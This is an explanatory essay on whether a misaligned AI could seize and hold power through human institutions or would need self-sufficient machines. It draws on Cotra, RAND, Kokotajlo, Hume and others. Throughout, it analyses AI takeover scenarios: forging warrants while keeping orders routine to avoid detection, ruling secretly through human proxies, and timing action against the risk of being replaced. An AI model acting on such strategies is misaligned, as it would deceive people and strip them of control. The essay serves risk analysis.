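# Could a misaligned AI take over through human institutions, without a robot army?

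## What a takeover would require

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over the main decisions of a state or of the world, and people cannot take that control back. Alan Turing raised the idea in a piece published after his death, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control. I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, two other founding figures of computing, shared the worry. Experts today disagree widely about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

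An AI system is software that runs on computers people own, power and repair. The disagreement is partly about whether it would need a robot army to rule anyone, or whether existing armies, police forces and ministries might do as it directed. The answer depends a good deal on what the AI is trying to achieve, and the usual vocabulary tends to make this unclear.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

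A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. It need not be malicious. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, much as people with very different ambitions all seek money. The philosopher Adam Bales sets out this argument in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, although he guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

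Disempowerment means that people permanently lose control over their collective future, whether or not they survive. Bales distinguishes three forms. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. In incapacitation, people can no longer reliably find food and shelter, form friendships or build a life worth having. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer has any say in how civilisation develops. Losing control over the collective future is disenfranchisement in his terms, and it could happen without much incapacitation, since people might live comfortably in a world whose direction they no longer influence.

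People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so by their definition enough disruption can destroy it. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, which comes from relying too heavily on AI for important decisions. A takeover is a form of active loss of control.

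An AI takeover need not lead to human extinction. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, literal extinction would be about 25% likely and the expected death toll would be about half of the people now living. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. John-Clark Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because he thinks people would fight back.

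Disempowerment and extinction also require different things of the AI. To disempower people, an AI has to be able to enforce its decisions. People can go on working, and their work may keep the AI running. Bales suggests that an AI might want power over people so that it could use their labour and stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons are strongest for an AI of middling ability. A very weak system could not get such power, and a very strong one would gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human anger.

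Killing everyone would remove the threat people pose to an AI, but also the labour it relies on. AI Impacts, a research group, calls it suicide for an AI that still depends on a human-run electricity grid, spare parts and a supply of new chips. An AI indifferent to its own survival could still, in principle, destroy humanity and then fail along with the grid, and AI Impacts allows for an outcome in which both sides lose. But an AI with long-term plans would first need machines that can keep running without people. Greenblatt's estimates are consistent with this, since about 15 of his 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion, in which AI-run industry destroys the conditions people need to live. Industry could hardly expand that far unless machines already did the work.

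In a reply to a report by the think tank RAND on whether AI could kill everyone, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that loss of control would come before extinction, and that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry. The two outcomes might be years apart, or much longer.

### Three tasks

It helps, then, to split a takeover into the tasks of seizing control, holding it and doing without people.

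To take over, an AI would need to gain control of the main decisions before anyone could stop it. Human plotters have done this in a few days with the help of a fairly small number of people in the right posts.

Holding control takes longer and involves more people than seizing it. Officials retire or change their minds, subjects refuse to obey, and someone may find out that an AI is giving the orders. An AI that controlled only one state would also face all the others, while one that controlled the world would face only its own subjects and perhaps rival AI systems.

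An AI that did without people would need machines to generate electricity, mine ores, make chips and repair each other. Human dictators have seized power and held it for decades without having to do this.

Writers use "takeover", and the similar term "loss of control", for different parts of this sequence. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets a low bar. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it describes the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen with a single system that rules nobody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible, and *AI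 Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between the two. An AI has seized power but not secured it if people could still break its control, even at terrible cost.

Other definitions count only extreme outcomes. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes in 2022 that AIs could "defeat" humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not subtle manipulation. Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and he excludes power they acquire by trading with people in deals they largely honour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected definitions of loss of control and found them too diverse to yield a common one.

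Because "takeover" has several meanings, two people can argue about whether an AI would need robots without contradicting each other. One says it would not, thinking of the week when ministries and barracks begin to follow its directions, while the other says it would, thinking of a time years later when chip plants stop because they have no engineers. Most of the dispute about robots and institutions has this form. Once the tasks are separated, the remaining disagreement is about the middle one: how long an AI could hold power over people whose work it still needs.

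### Two thresholds

The institutional threshold is the point at which an AI can get enough existing organisations to follow its directions that people can no longer remove it. The organisations might be armies, police forces, courts, companies or utilities. Their staff need not know that they are following an AI's directions, and the definition does not require robots.

Nobody has a clear test for how many institutions an AI would need to capture. A few ministries would not be enough if the army could still have the AI's computers switched off, and the number required would vary with the country and with who was left to resist. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, considered a similar milestone (that AI systems could take over the world if they worked together) but decided against using it, partly because she finds it confusing what counts as a takeover.

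The self-sufficiency threshold is the point at which AI systems and their machines could maintain and reproduce themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died (Cotra 2026, *Self-sufficient AI*). Cotra meant this more concrete test to replace arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence", a term she considers too easy to water down, had already arrived.

Her post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence describes what passing the test would involve. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintained and eventually replaced the power supply, the buildings and the chips. To multiply, they might first make their software more efficient so that more copies could run on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power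 stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for exhausted materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. The power plants, mines, factories, chip plants and robots needed for all this make up the machine base.

The test covers what people have built and handed over to AI systems, as well as what those systems could do in principle. Suppose an AI had every skill needed to run power stations, but people still ran them. If all humans died, the AI might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed, and it would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the test. She expects companies to automate the production of AI quickly once they can, so anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She also expects an ambiguous period in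 which people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure how easily they could be replaced. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differ by decades on when AI will become self-sufficient.

She thinks it plausible that AI systems could in effect rule the world, and do so securely, while still needing people for some essential physical work. She therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for killing everyone but leaves open whether it is required for ruling everyone. She also notes that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. In that case, they would depend on people most heavily while they were working to become self-sufficient. For these reasons, she warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before adopting safeguards.

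An AI population's dependence on people could also fall anywhere between needing everybody and needing nobody. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra calls full self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests that weaker versions will probably matter more for policy. One could ask how many people a given AI population needs, and whether they must be specialists or could be anyone able to follow instructions.

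In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra places fully automated national militaries well past the point of bare self-sufficiency. She describes three levels of automation for any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines can produce at least some output with no people involved. At parity, removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. Bare self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in the production of AI, including chips and power, while Cotra associates fully automated militaries with supremacy in that same sector. If she is right, machines could survive without humanity while human soldiers still filled most of the world's armies. Her ordering is a forecast, and a government could decide to automate its army sooner.

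The two thresholds could be crossed in either order. An AI might gain the obedience of institutions while people still ran every mine. Machines might also become self-sufficient while humans remained firmly in control, and then no takeover would have happened.

### The objection that software has no body

The question of robots and institutions grew out of an older, simpler objection that a computer program has no arms or legs with which to overpower anyone. One reply came from Nick Bostrom, whose case Karnofsky summarises. He imagined an AI that could develop advanced weapons that were cheap and quick to build yet powerful enough to overcome human militaries.

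A simpler reply is that an AI could act through people. Karnofsky's short answer begins with AIs recruiting human allies. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also argues that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people, and notes that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. This answers the objection that an AI couldn't act in the physical world. It leaves open how much an AI could get people to do, and whether they would keep doing it once they knew what they were helping.

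Writers hold four views on what a takeover would require. Some think obedient institutions are enough, because armies, police forces and agencies would carry out an AI's orders if they looked routine, so it would need no loyal fighters or machines of its own. Others think no takeover can last until machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, because people can always stop cooperating with an AI that depends on them. Karnofsky and those who argue like him expect an AI to use human allies and captured institutions to build these machines, so that it would need people only for a time. A fourth group thinks the need for human participation is still a check on any seizure of power, but one that will weaken as robots replace soldiers and AI workers make strikes ineffective. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes this danger for coups by small groups of people.

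## The argument that obedient institutions are enough

No human ruler has ever enforced his will with his own hands. People who think an AI could do without fighters of its own start from this fact, and their argument runs in five steps:

1. Organisations made up of people, such as armies, police forces and courts, exercise force.
2. Their members mostly act on instructions whose origin and purpose they cannot check.
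3. AI systems may come to write, route or shape those instructions.
4. Whoever controls the instructions controls the force.
5. That control, if it lasts long enough, is a takeover.

Few people dispute that organisations exercise force. When a president orders an arrest, officers carry it out, and they depend on a chain of command, a payroll and a supply of fuel. Automating an army would not change this much, since the machines would follow instructions too.

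The claim that people can't check their instructions holds best for junior staff doing routine work. A clerk who stops a pension, or a private who guards a bridge, rarely learns who originally wanted this done or why. Either could call someone to ask, but few do, because asking takes time and is usually pointless. The claim holds less well at the top, where people took part in the decision. It can also fail for the most serious orders. For example, armed forces with nuclear weapons require crews to authenticate a launch order before acting on it.

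Whether AI systems will write, route or shape instructions depends on how organisations choose to use them. Drafting alone gives an AI system little control, because a minister who reads and rewrites every memo is still deciding. The system gains control when people sign things they have not read, or when software passes orders on without anyone looking at them. Shaping is harder to notice, because a commander may give every order himself and still do what an AI system intends if he knows only what the system has shown him.

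The weakest premise is that whoever controls the instructions controls the force. People obey an instruction because they believe it comes from somebody entitled to give it, and because it resembles the instructions they usually get. An AI that controlled the channel could send any instruction, but staff would obey only some of them. A general who saw his troops moving on orders he never gave could also reach them outside that channel, by telephoning them, driving to the barracks or going on television. So controlling the instructions gives only limited control of force, because people are most likely to obey orders that change little. An AI would have to take over using only orders people would already accept, or gradually get them to accept orders they would once have questioned.

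The final premise is nearly true by definition, but "long enough" leaves out what the AI must do with the time. An AI could direct people for ten years without having taken over if they would all stop obeying on the day they learned the truth, because they could then take back control. To take over, it would have to use those years to put something in place that would survive discovery, such as office-holders who owed it their careers.

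### Rule by opinion

Around 1550, as a young man, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie argued that rulers depend on the people they rule. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which Harry Kurz translated into English in 1942, he asks why a million people serve one man, often a feeble one, who has no power except what they give him. He points out that the tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else, and relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another.

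David Hume gave a more exact answer in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, because "Force is always on the side of the governed", and he thought this as true of military despotisms as of free governments. A Roman emperor might force unarmed subjects to act against their will, but he had to lead his own guards through what they believed. Hume thought the most important beliefs were about the public interest, the right to power and the right to property. He ranked fear, affection and the hope of reward below these, because none of them could found a government alone. A tyrant's own strength doesn't reach far, for example, so people fear him only if they think others will obey him.

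Much of this supports the argument from obedient institutions. If even an emperor's strength came from other people, an AI's lack of a body is no special handicap. The AI also would not have to create the beliefs that lead people to obey. Hume thought wisdom and virtue give someone little influence without "a public character", meaning a standing that people already recognise. An AI that worked through a ministry would benefit from the ministry's standing and people's long habit of obeying it. Hume also observed that a wealthy class with no constitutional share of power cannot easily claim authority, but one with even a small share can gradually extend it, as the House of Commons had done. An AI with a minor official role might be able to do the same.

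La Boétie came even closer to the modern worry when he described how the Assyrian kings showed themselves as rarely as possible. Whole nations, he wrote, submitted more readily because they did not know what sort of master they had, and hardly knew whether they had one. He also thought obedience became a habit, with each new generation doing willingly what the first was forced to do.

But La Boétie and Hume both knew that opinion can change. La Boétie asked his readers only to stop supporting the tyrant, not to overthrow him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, calls the acquiescence of early peoples in their chiefs "voluntary, and therefore precarious". An AI ruling in secret would be in an especially precarious position, because once people found out about it, they would not believe it had a right to rule. Soldiers who thought they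 were serving the republic would learn that they had been serving an AI, and nothing in Hume's account suggests that they would keep obeying it out of respect.

But withdrawing obedience is harder than La Boétie makes it sound. If each soldier obeys partly because he presumes the others will, nobody wants to be the first to refuse, even when most would like to. The obstacle may be that people cannot tell what their neighbours would do, rather than the lack of will that La Boétie blamed. So even after people discovered an AI's role, they would have to learn that others also knew and were ready to act. An AI that controlled much of their communication could make that difficult.

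### The arrest warrant

A commenter in an online discussion of AI takeover gave an everyday example of the argument. When police officers check someone's identity and the computer shows a warrant, they arrest the person on the basis of that record, without any robot being involved.

The officer in this example is behaving sensibly. The database is usually right, he can't inspect the court file at the roadside, and he would have to explain himself if he released a wanted man on a hunch. If an AI had entered a false warrant, the screen would look the same, and the suspect's protests would sound like any other suspect's. So the example does show that armed people will use force against a stranger because of a record whose author they don't know. Soldiers have also acted on forged orders in a few historical cases.

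However, the officer is obeying the court, and the computer only relays the message. He doesn't need to ask questions because he knows that somebody else soon will. In a working legal system, the prisoner sees a lawyer and then a judge, who asks for the file and releases the prisoner if there isn't one. The officer makes the arrest so readily largely because it is lawful in form, routine and reversible.

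A seizure of power would have fewer of them. Its targets would include the judges, legislators and commanders who could countermand the orders, and an officer ordered to detain the chief justice would probably call someone to check. Releasing everybody a week later would defeat the purpose. The seizure would also require a great many such orders, and each would give someone another chance to notice that something was wrong.

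Suppose, for illustration, that investigators have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of tracing each false order to the AI. If the AI ordered ten false arrests, there would be a 99% chance that none was traced to it. That chance would fall to 37% for a thousand arrests and to less than 1% for five thousand. A careful AI would lower the risk per order by choosing orders that people were unlikely to check, but investigators who found one forged warrant would look for others, which would raise it. Either way, unusual orders add to exposure risk, the monthly chance that people discover the AI's hidden role and its control collapses.

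The warrant example applies much better to a slow takeover than to a sudden one. Promotions, budgets, licences and prosecutions are mostly lawful and dull. An AI that influenced thousands of them over several years might change who commanded the army without giving any order that looked like part of a coup. People could reverse any one of these decisions, but they would have little reason to unless they noticed a pattern. However, a slow takeover would have to stay secret for years, which gives people more time to discover it.

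### Who knows about the AI

Writers who predict that people would carry out an AI's orders can mean quite different things, depending on who knows about the AI.

The arrest warrant is a case of unwitting compliance, in which people carry out an instruction without knowing that it came from an AI or what it is for. They need not be disloyal, greedy or even especially gullible. But unwitting compliance depends completely on secrecy. Everyone from the constable to the minister has to keep believing that the orders are what they seem, so one credible revelation could undermine compliance at every level at once.

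With a captured or persuaded leader, the staff knowingly obey a president or general whose authority they recognise, and only the AI's influence over that person is secret. Such a leader is a human proxy, meaning a person with authority or ambition through whom an AI acts, whether or not the person knows it. He might think he just has a very good adviser. Exposure would do less damage here than under unwitting compliance, since leaders take advice from all sorts of people and supporters who like the results may not care where the ideas came from. The difficulty is that the leader can change his mind, lose office or die, and his successor may listen to someone else.

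Willing collaborators know that they are helping an AI and do it anyway, whether for money, office or conviction. La Boétie's account of tyranny fits this version well. He thought a chain of profit kept a tyrant in power. Five or six people had the ruler's ear, six hundred profited under them, and six thousand more under those, until millions had something to lose. He thought guards mattered little, and claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. A regime built on willing collaborators needs to hide who is in charge only until the collaborators can defend themselves.

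An AI that relies on human collaborators has to keep rewarding them, and they can bargain with it, inform on it or change sides. They also have to trust that it will keep its promises once it no longer needs their help. La Boétie thought that people who grew rich under tyrants usually ended in ruin, but tyrants still seem to have always found people willing to serve them.

An AI could combine these kinds of compliance. It might have a few collaborators, a president who believed he had a good adviser, and a civil service that noticed nothing. But evidence for one kind of compliance is not evidence for the others. The example of the officer with the warrant shows how little people check, which has no bearing on whether anyone would serve an AI openly. Combining them is also risky, because any collaborator could reveal the secret that the civil service's obedience depends on. Experiments on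 obedience and persuasion could help show how common each kind of compliance would be.

### The market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from an online forum, argues that an AI could take power by working through ambitious leaders. It grew out of an argument with a friend who held that the market for power is close to efficient. In an efficient market, easy profits don't last because competitors are looking for them too. Similarly, if there were an easy way to seize a country, someone would already have used it, and others would have learned to guard against it. People also notice strange events and push back while the attempt is under way, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next.

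The essayist replied that if Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte could take over nations, a superintelligent AI could too, by choosing a human proxy and helping that person do it. More realistically, it would back several proxies and put more effort behind those who made progress. The essayist expects an AI to find much faster routes to power and offers this one as a lower bound on what persuasion could achieve.

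The essayist argues that twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and that an AI planning to dispense with people later would not need much more power than that. One might object that political systems constrain even dictators, but the essayist replies that Stalin still got the atomic bomb. AI surveillance should also make it easier for a future dictator to keep subordinates in line.

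Luck is a harder objection to meet. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and perhaps nobody can steer towards such opportunities on purpose. The essayist replies that an AI could also fail for years and wait, that political agitators know ways to destabilise a stable society, and that AI will probably bring crises of its own, for example through unemployment. Besides, an explicit and ruthless desire for total power is rare in the general population and much less rare among dictators, which the essayist takes as evidence that they were succeeding at something they had set out to do. (A footnote concedes that Bonaparte was more of an opportunist.)

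This inference is weaker than it looks. Lottery winners are also much more likely than other people to have bought tickets, yet most people who buy tickets don't win. To judge how reliably ambition and skill lead to success, we would need to know how often plotters with both fail, and the essayist agrees that most of them do.

Backing many proxies is the more interesting reply, because no single proxy has to be likely to succeed. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, fifty of them would give a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But suppose each proxy is as likely to expose the AI behind him as to succeed, and one exposure ends the scheme. Adding proxies would then bring a result sooner, but the chance of success would never exceed 50%. The plan works only if proxies mostly fail without anyone learning from their failures, which contradicts the friend's picture of a reactive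 society.

The historical examples also support the friend's view more than the essay acknowledges. Coalitions of other states removed Bonaparte twice and destroyed Hitler's government after twelve years, so the market for power did correct itself in those cases, though slowly and through wars that killed millions. Lenin's party supports the essay better, since it ruled for about seventy years. In all three cases, though, the followers knew whom they were following, and many of them believed in him.

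The essayist cites people who have wrecked their own lives under the influence of chatbots as evidence that an AI could find proxies, and suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets. But such self-destructive devotion is far from the competence needed to take over a country. One commenter on the essay thought an AI would most need young professionals, such as engineers and security experts, but said they seemed surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI. Another suspected that superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has optimised people heavily for persuading one another but hardly at all for proving theorems.

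Another comment on the market for power is that if AI made everybody more persuasive, more people might compete for power, which could spread it more widely. This seems plausible where several AI systems of similar ability serve different people, but it would be little help against one system well ahead of the rest.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), used earlier examples of conquerors who began with few soldiers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Each captured the emperor and for a while gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

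Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a great deal in a short time with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between humans and robots, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The conqueror has to become the claimant people expect others to settle on, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. This is close to Hume's point that a ruler's power rests partly on what people assume about one another.

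Historians agree that the allies were important, and put the point more strongly. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), argues that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native help. The people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades, contributed most, supplying tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, local knowledge, food and a refuge. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the popular story that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Jeremy Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, argues similarly that Spanish writers in Peru concealed how much they owed to Andean allies and diplomacy. They described Spanish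 domination while writing from colonial centres surrounded by a vast territory the Spanish did not control.

This history does help the argument from obedient institutions. Local armies did most of the fighting for outsiders who made up roughly one per cent of the force. Carballo explains that Spain's native allies did not expect the direct rule it went on to impose, because a dominant Mesoamerican city usually taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk also pointed out that the Spaniards at first left most local power structures in place and worked through local elites and the existing tribute system. People might help an AI for their own reasons and misjudge the outcome just as badly as Spain's allies did.

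It is less certain how much of the success came from cunning. Matthew Barnett objected that Old World diseases, especially smallpox, explain the American conquests far better than strategy or technology does. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but dropped that limit after reading three long histories. His best counterexample is Afonso, who had no plague or civil war to help him, though he wanted only ports rather than whole empires.

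The conquests are a much weaker precedent for rule by a hidden AI. The Tlaxcaltecs fought Cortés and later joined him knowingly and willingly, so their case is not evidence that people would comply unwittingly. Ruling through captured leaders also proved unreliable. Within months of Cortés taking the Aztec emperor hostage, the capital had rebelled, the emperor was dead, and the Spaniards had fought their way out with heavy losses. Manco Inca, the main puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

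The Spaniards survived both crises partly because they had fighters of their own. When orders given through an emperor stopped working, they could still defend a palace or retreat to a city whose people had chosen to ally with them. An AI that ruled only through unwitting institutions would have no soldiers or allies if those institutions stopped obeying. It would have only the machines it could keep running without them.

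## The argument that a takeover needs machines that can run without people

No AI system can yet keep itself running for long without the people who make its chips, look after its data centres and repair the grid. An AI with long-term plans therefore has a strong reason not to kill those people, or turn them against it, until machines can do their work. Some people take this dependence argument to mean that no takeover can last until AI systems reach the self-sufficiency threshold.

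An AI that lost its human staff would run short of electricity first. One participant in an online debate about this expected power grids to collapse within days. The chips would last longer, about five to seven years by AI Impacts' estimate, but making new ones is far harder than restarting a power station. Only a few companies can do each step, and they operate in different parts of the world. Much of their knowledge is unwritten, so engineers learn it from each other on the job, and rival organisations have struggled to copy it.

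### Why an AI would wait

AI Impacts says that a sufficiently intelligent AI might work all this out for itself, but couldn't be sure until it had tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would help less than one might expect, since hardly any of the people who have such hands can make a chip. So a careful AI would want to practise first, and people would probably notice, because it is much easier to see whether an AI is running a chip plant than whether it is lying about its goals.

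This is a good point, but it assumes practising would look suspicious. If chipmakers had already begun handing their plants over to AI systems, an AI could practise openly as part of its job. AI Impacts warns of a version of this danger, in which people might themselves ask an AI to test whether it could recreate itself.

The argument also assumes that an AI can wait without much risk of being discovered or replaced. Suppose an AI thinks it would have a 30% chance of keeping itself running if it killed everyone today, and a 90% chance in three years, when companies will have automated more factories. If there is a 10% chance each year that people discover its plans or replace it with a newer model, waiting gives it about a 66% chance overall, so it does better to wait. If the yearly chance is 40%, waiting gives it only about 19%, so it does better to act at once. These numbers are invented,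 but they illustrate that needing people gives an AI a reason to wait only if it expects to last long enough. AI companies replace their models often, and an AI that expected a rival to overtake it might also act early despite poor odds, because it expected worse odds later.

### Killing people and ruling them

Even so, the argument shows that an AI would have little reason to kill everyone while it still needed people, provided it wanted to survive and was in no hurry.

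In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who accepts the dependence argument could agree with him only if they thought either that machines might replace people in power stations and chip plants by the mid-2030s, or that an AI might kill everyone without being sure of surviving.

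The argument establishes much less about takeover in general. An AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to repair the grid, but an AI that ruled people could keep them repairing it. To rule this out, the argument also has to assume that people would stop work once they knew they were working for an AI, and that the AI could neither prevent this nor outlast it. How long chips last has no bearing on that claim about human behaviour.

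Human rulers also depend on other people's work, but a refusal to work could affect an AI faster if enough of the right people refused together. A king whose servants walked out could live for weeks on stored food, while a data centre that loses its power supply runs only until its backup fuel is gone.

AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave the people with the relevant skills, or persuade them perfectly, until it had learned those skills itself. The organization agrees that this might work but thinks it would be significantly harder than persuading a smaller, chosen group, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people in many countries.

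That may overestimate how much persuading the AI would have to do. An engineer in a chip plant already makes chips for customers he has never met and whose plans he doesn't know. He would need persuading only if he learned that the customer was an AI that had seized power. His government would learn it too, and could stop the exports. An AI that openly ruled one country might therefore lose access to new chips, while one that ruled in secret could buy them like any other customer.

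### The RAND study and a reply

In May 2025, the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of what an AI would need to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. For nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, they asked whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

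The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but could not rule out extinction through pathogens. They accepted that deliberately heating the climate could in principle kill everyone, and so might refute their hypothesis, but they were unsure how an AI would be instrumental in causing this. Vermeer judges overall that extinction would be very hard to achieve, though not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

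They also identified four things an AI would need: extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. Vermeer reports that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps without intending to.

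The last requirement supports the dependence argument, though RAND gives a slightly different reason for it. Some people would survive the first disaster, so the AI would have to keep working after society had begun to collapse. By then, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

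But the same list includes persuading people. An AI would need human help while it prepared, and machines once that help was gone. So even in a study of extinction, where doing without people matters most, the AI first has to rely on them. The study gives no reason to think an AI that stopped at that stage, with people alive and still working for it, would have failed to take over.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar point in its published reply, arguing that those who take power seldom do so by killing all their subjects. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered.

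The Rotterdam figure leaves out the German army, which made the threat believable. It had invaded four days earlier and could have destroyed other Dutch cities in the same way. An AI that wanted a country to surrender would need a comparable force, and could get one only through people or machines that followed its directions. Still, the example shows that a conqueror can succeed with far less killing than RAND was looking for.

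The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. No study could fully meet this objection, because researchers can't list methods that nobody has thought of, but it does mean that RAND's failure to find an easy route is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Another complaint is that RAND's pathogen scenario requires widespread general-purpose robots, when an AI might hire people instead. This seems less fair, since The Sociable quotes the report as allowing for either human assistance or capable robots.

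RAND and the Observatory are mostly answering different questions. Vermeer says his team considered only human extinction, and its findings are consistent with people losing control much more easily than they could be wiped out. He then draws on those findings to advise against halting AI development. That advice would also have to account for takeovers that leave most people alive, which his study did not examine.

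### A robot build-up that people can see

The online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that if an AI built ordinary robots and factories to replace people, people would notice and attack before it had finished. Until then, the AI would need a constant supply of electricity and would run in a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or switch off.

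The author therefore has the AI take over a country before it builds anything. A country is presumably attractive because it comes with land, industry and armed forces that deter foreign attacks. The AI would need no robots for this step. It might, for example, advise a politician who wins an election, or run a system of electronic government. It would then rule through human puppets and keep its own role secret, because the author assumes that nobody would welcome an AI takeover. It would start with one country because a method that suits a dictatorship may not suit a democracy, and carrying out several such schemes at once would be hard.

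The robots would come only after that. Many would be humanoid, because they would have to operate machinery designed for people. Robots would also build more robots. The author guesses that this might take about a year and expects chip plants to be the main difficulty.

In this report's terms, the AI crosses the institutional threshold in one country and uses that country to reach self-sufficiency. The post's claim, like its title, is limited to killing everyone. The author writes that an AI could come to rule the world without robots "just by enslaving" people, and would need robots only if it wanted to rule a world without people.

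The plan has a weak point that the author partly acknowledges. The robot economy has to start out hidden and then grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy. A year seems very short for that much growth, and no single country could hide it for long. Foreign governments that realised what was happening would have strong reason to strike early, while the AI was weakest. The time needed for this growth would also give other AI systems time to take over other countries.

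The AI might do better to make the build-up look ordinary than to hide it. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots already in use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If companies everywhere were buying robots for factories and warehouses, a government would learn little from seeing a rival country buy them too. The post's author agreed in discussion that the robots would have to look peaceful. So the claim that a build-up invites attack holds for a secret or obviously military build-up, but much less well for one that happens through ordinary commercial sales.

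### Rebuilding from scrap

The main reply to the dependence argument is that an AI could make do with much less than an economy. Suppose everyone has died, and one AI about as clever as a great scientist is left running on a chip wired to a solar panel, with two robots it operates remotely. It sends the robots to collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres. Each chip runs another copy of the AI, and the copies use scrap to build more robots, which collect more chips.

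People who make this reply have answers to the obvious difficulties. The grid would fail, but rooftop solar panels can last 25 to 30 years. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, though a good electrician could rewire them. Data centres hold huge numbers of chips, and an AI that couldn't replace its chips would presumably keep them cool and free of dust, so they might last for decades. Robots could repair one another.

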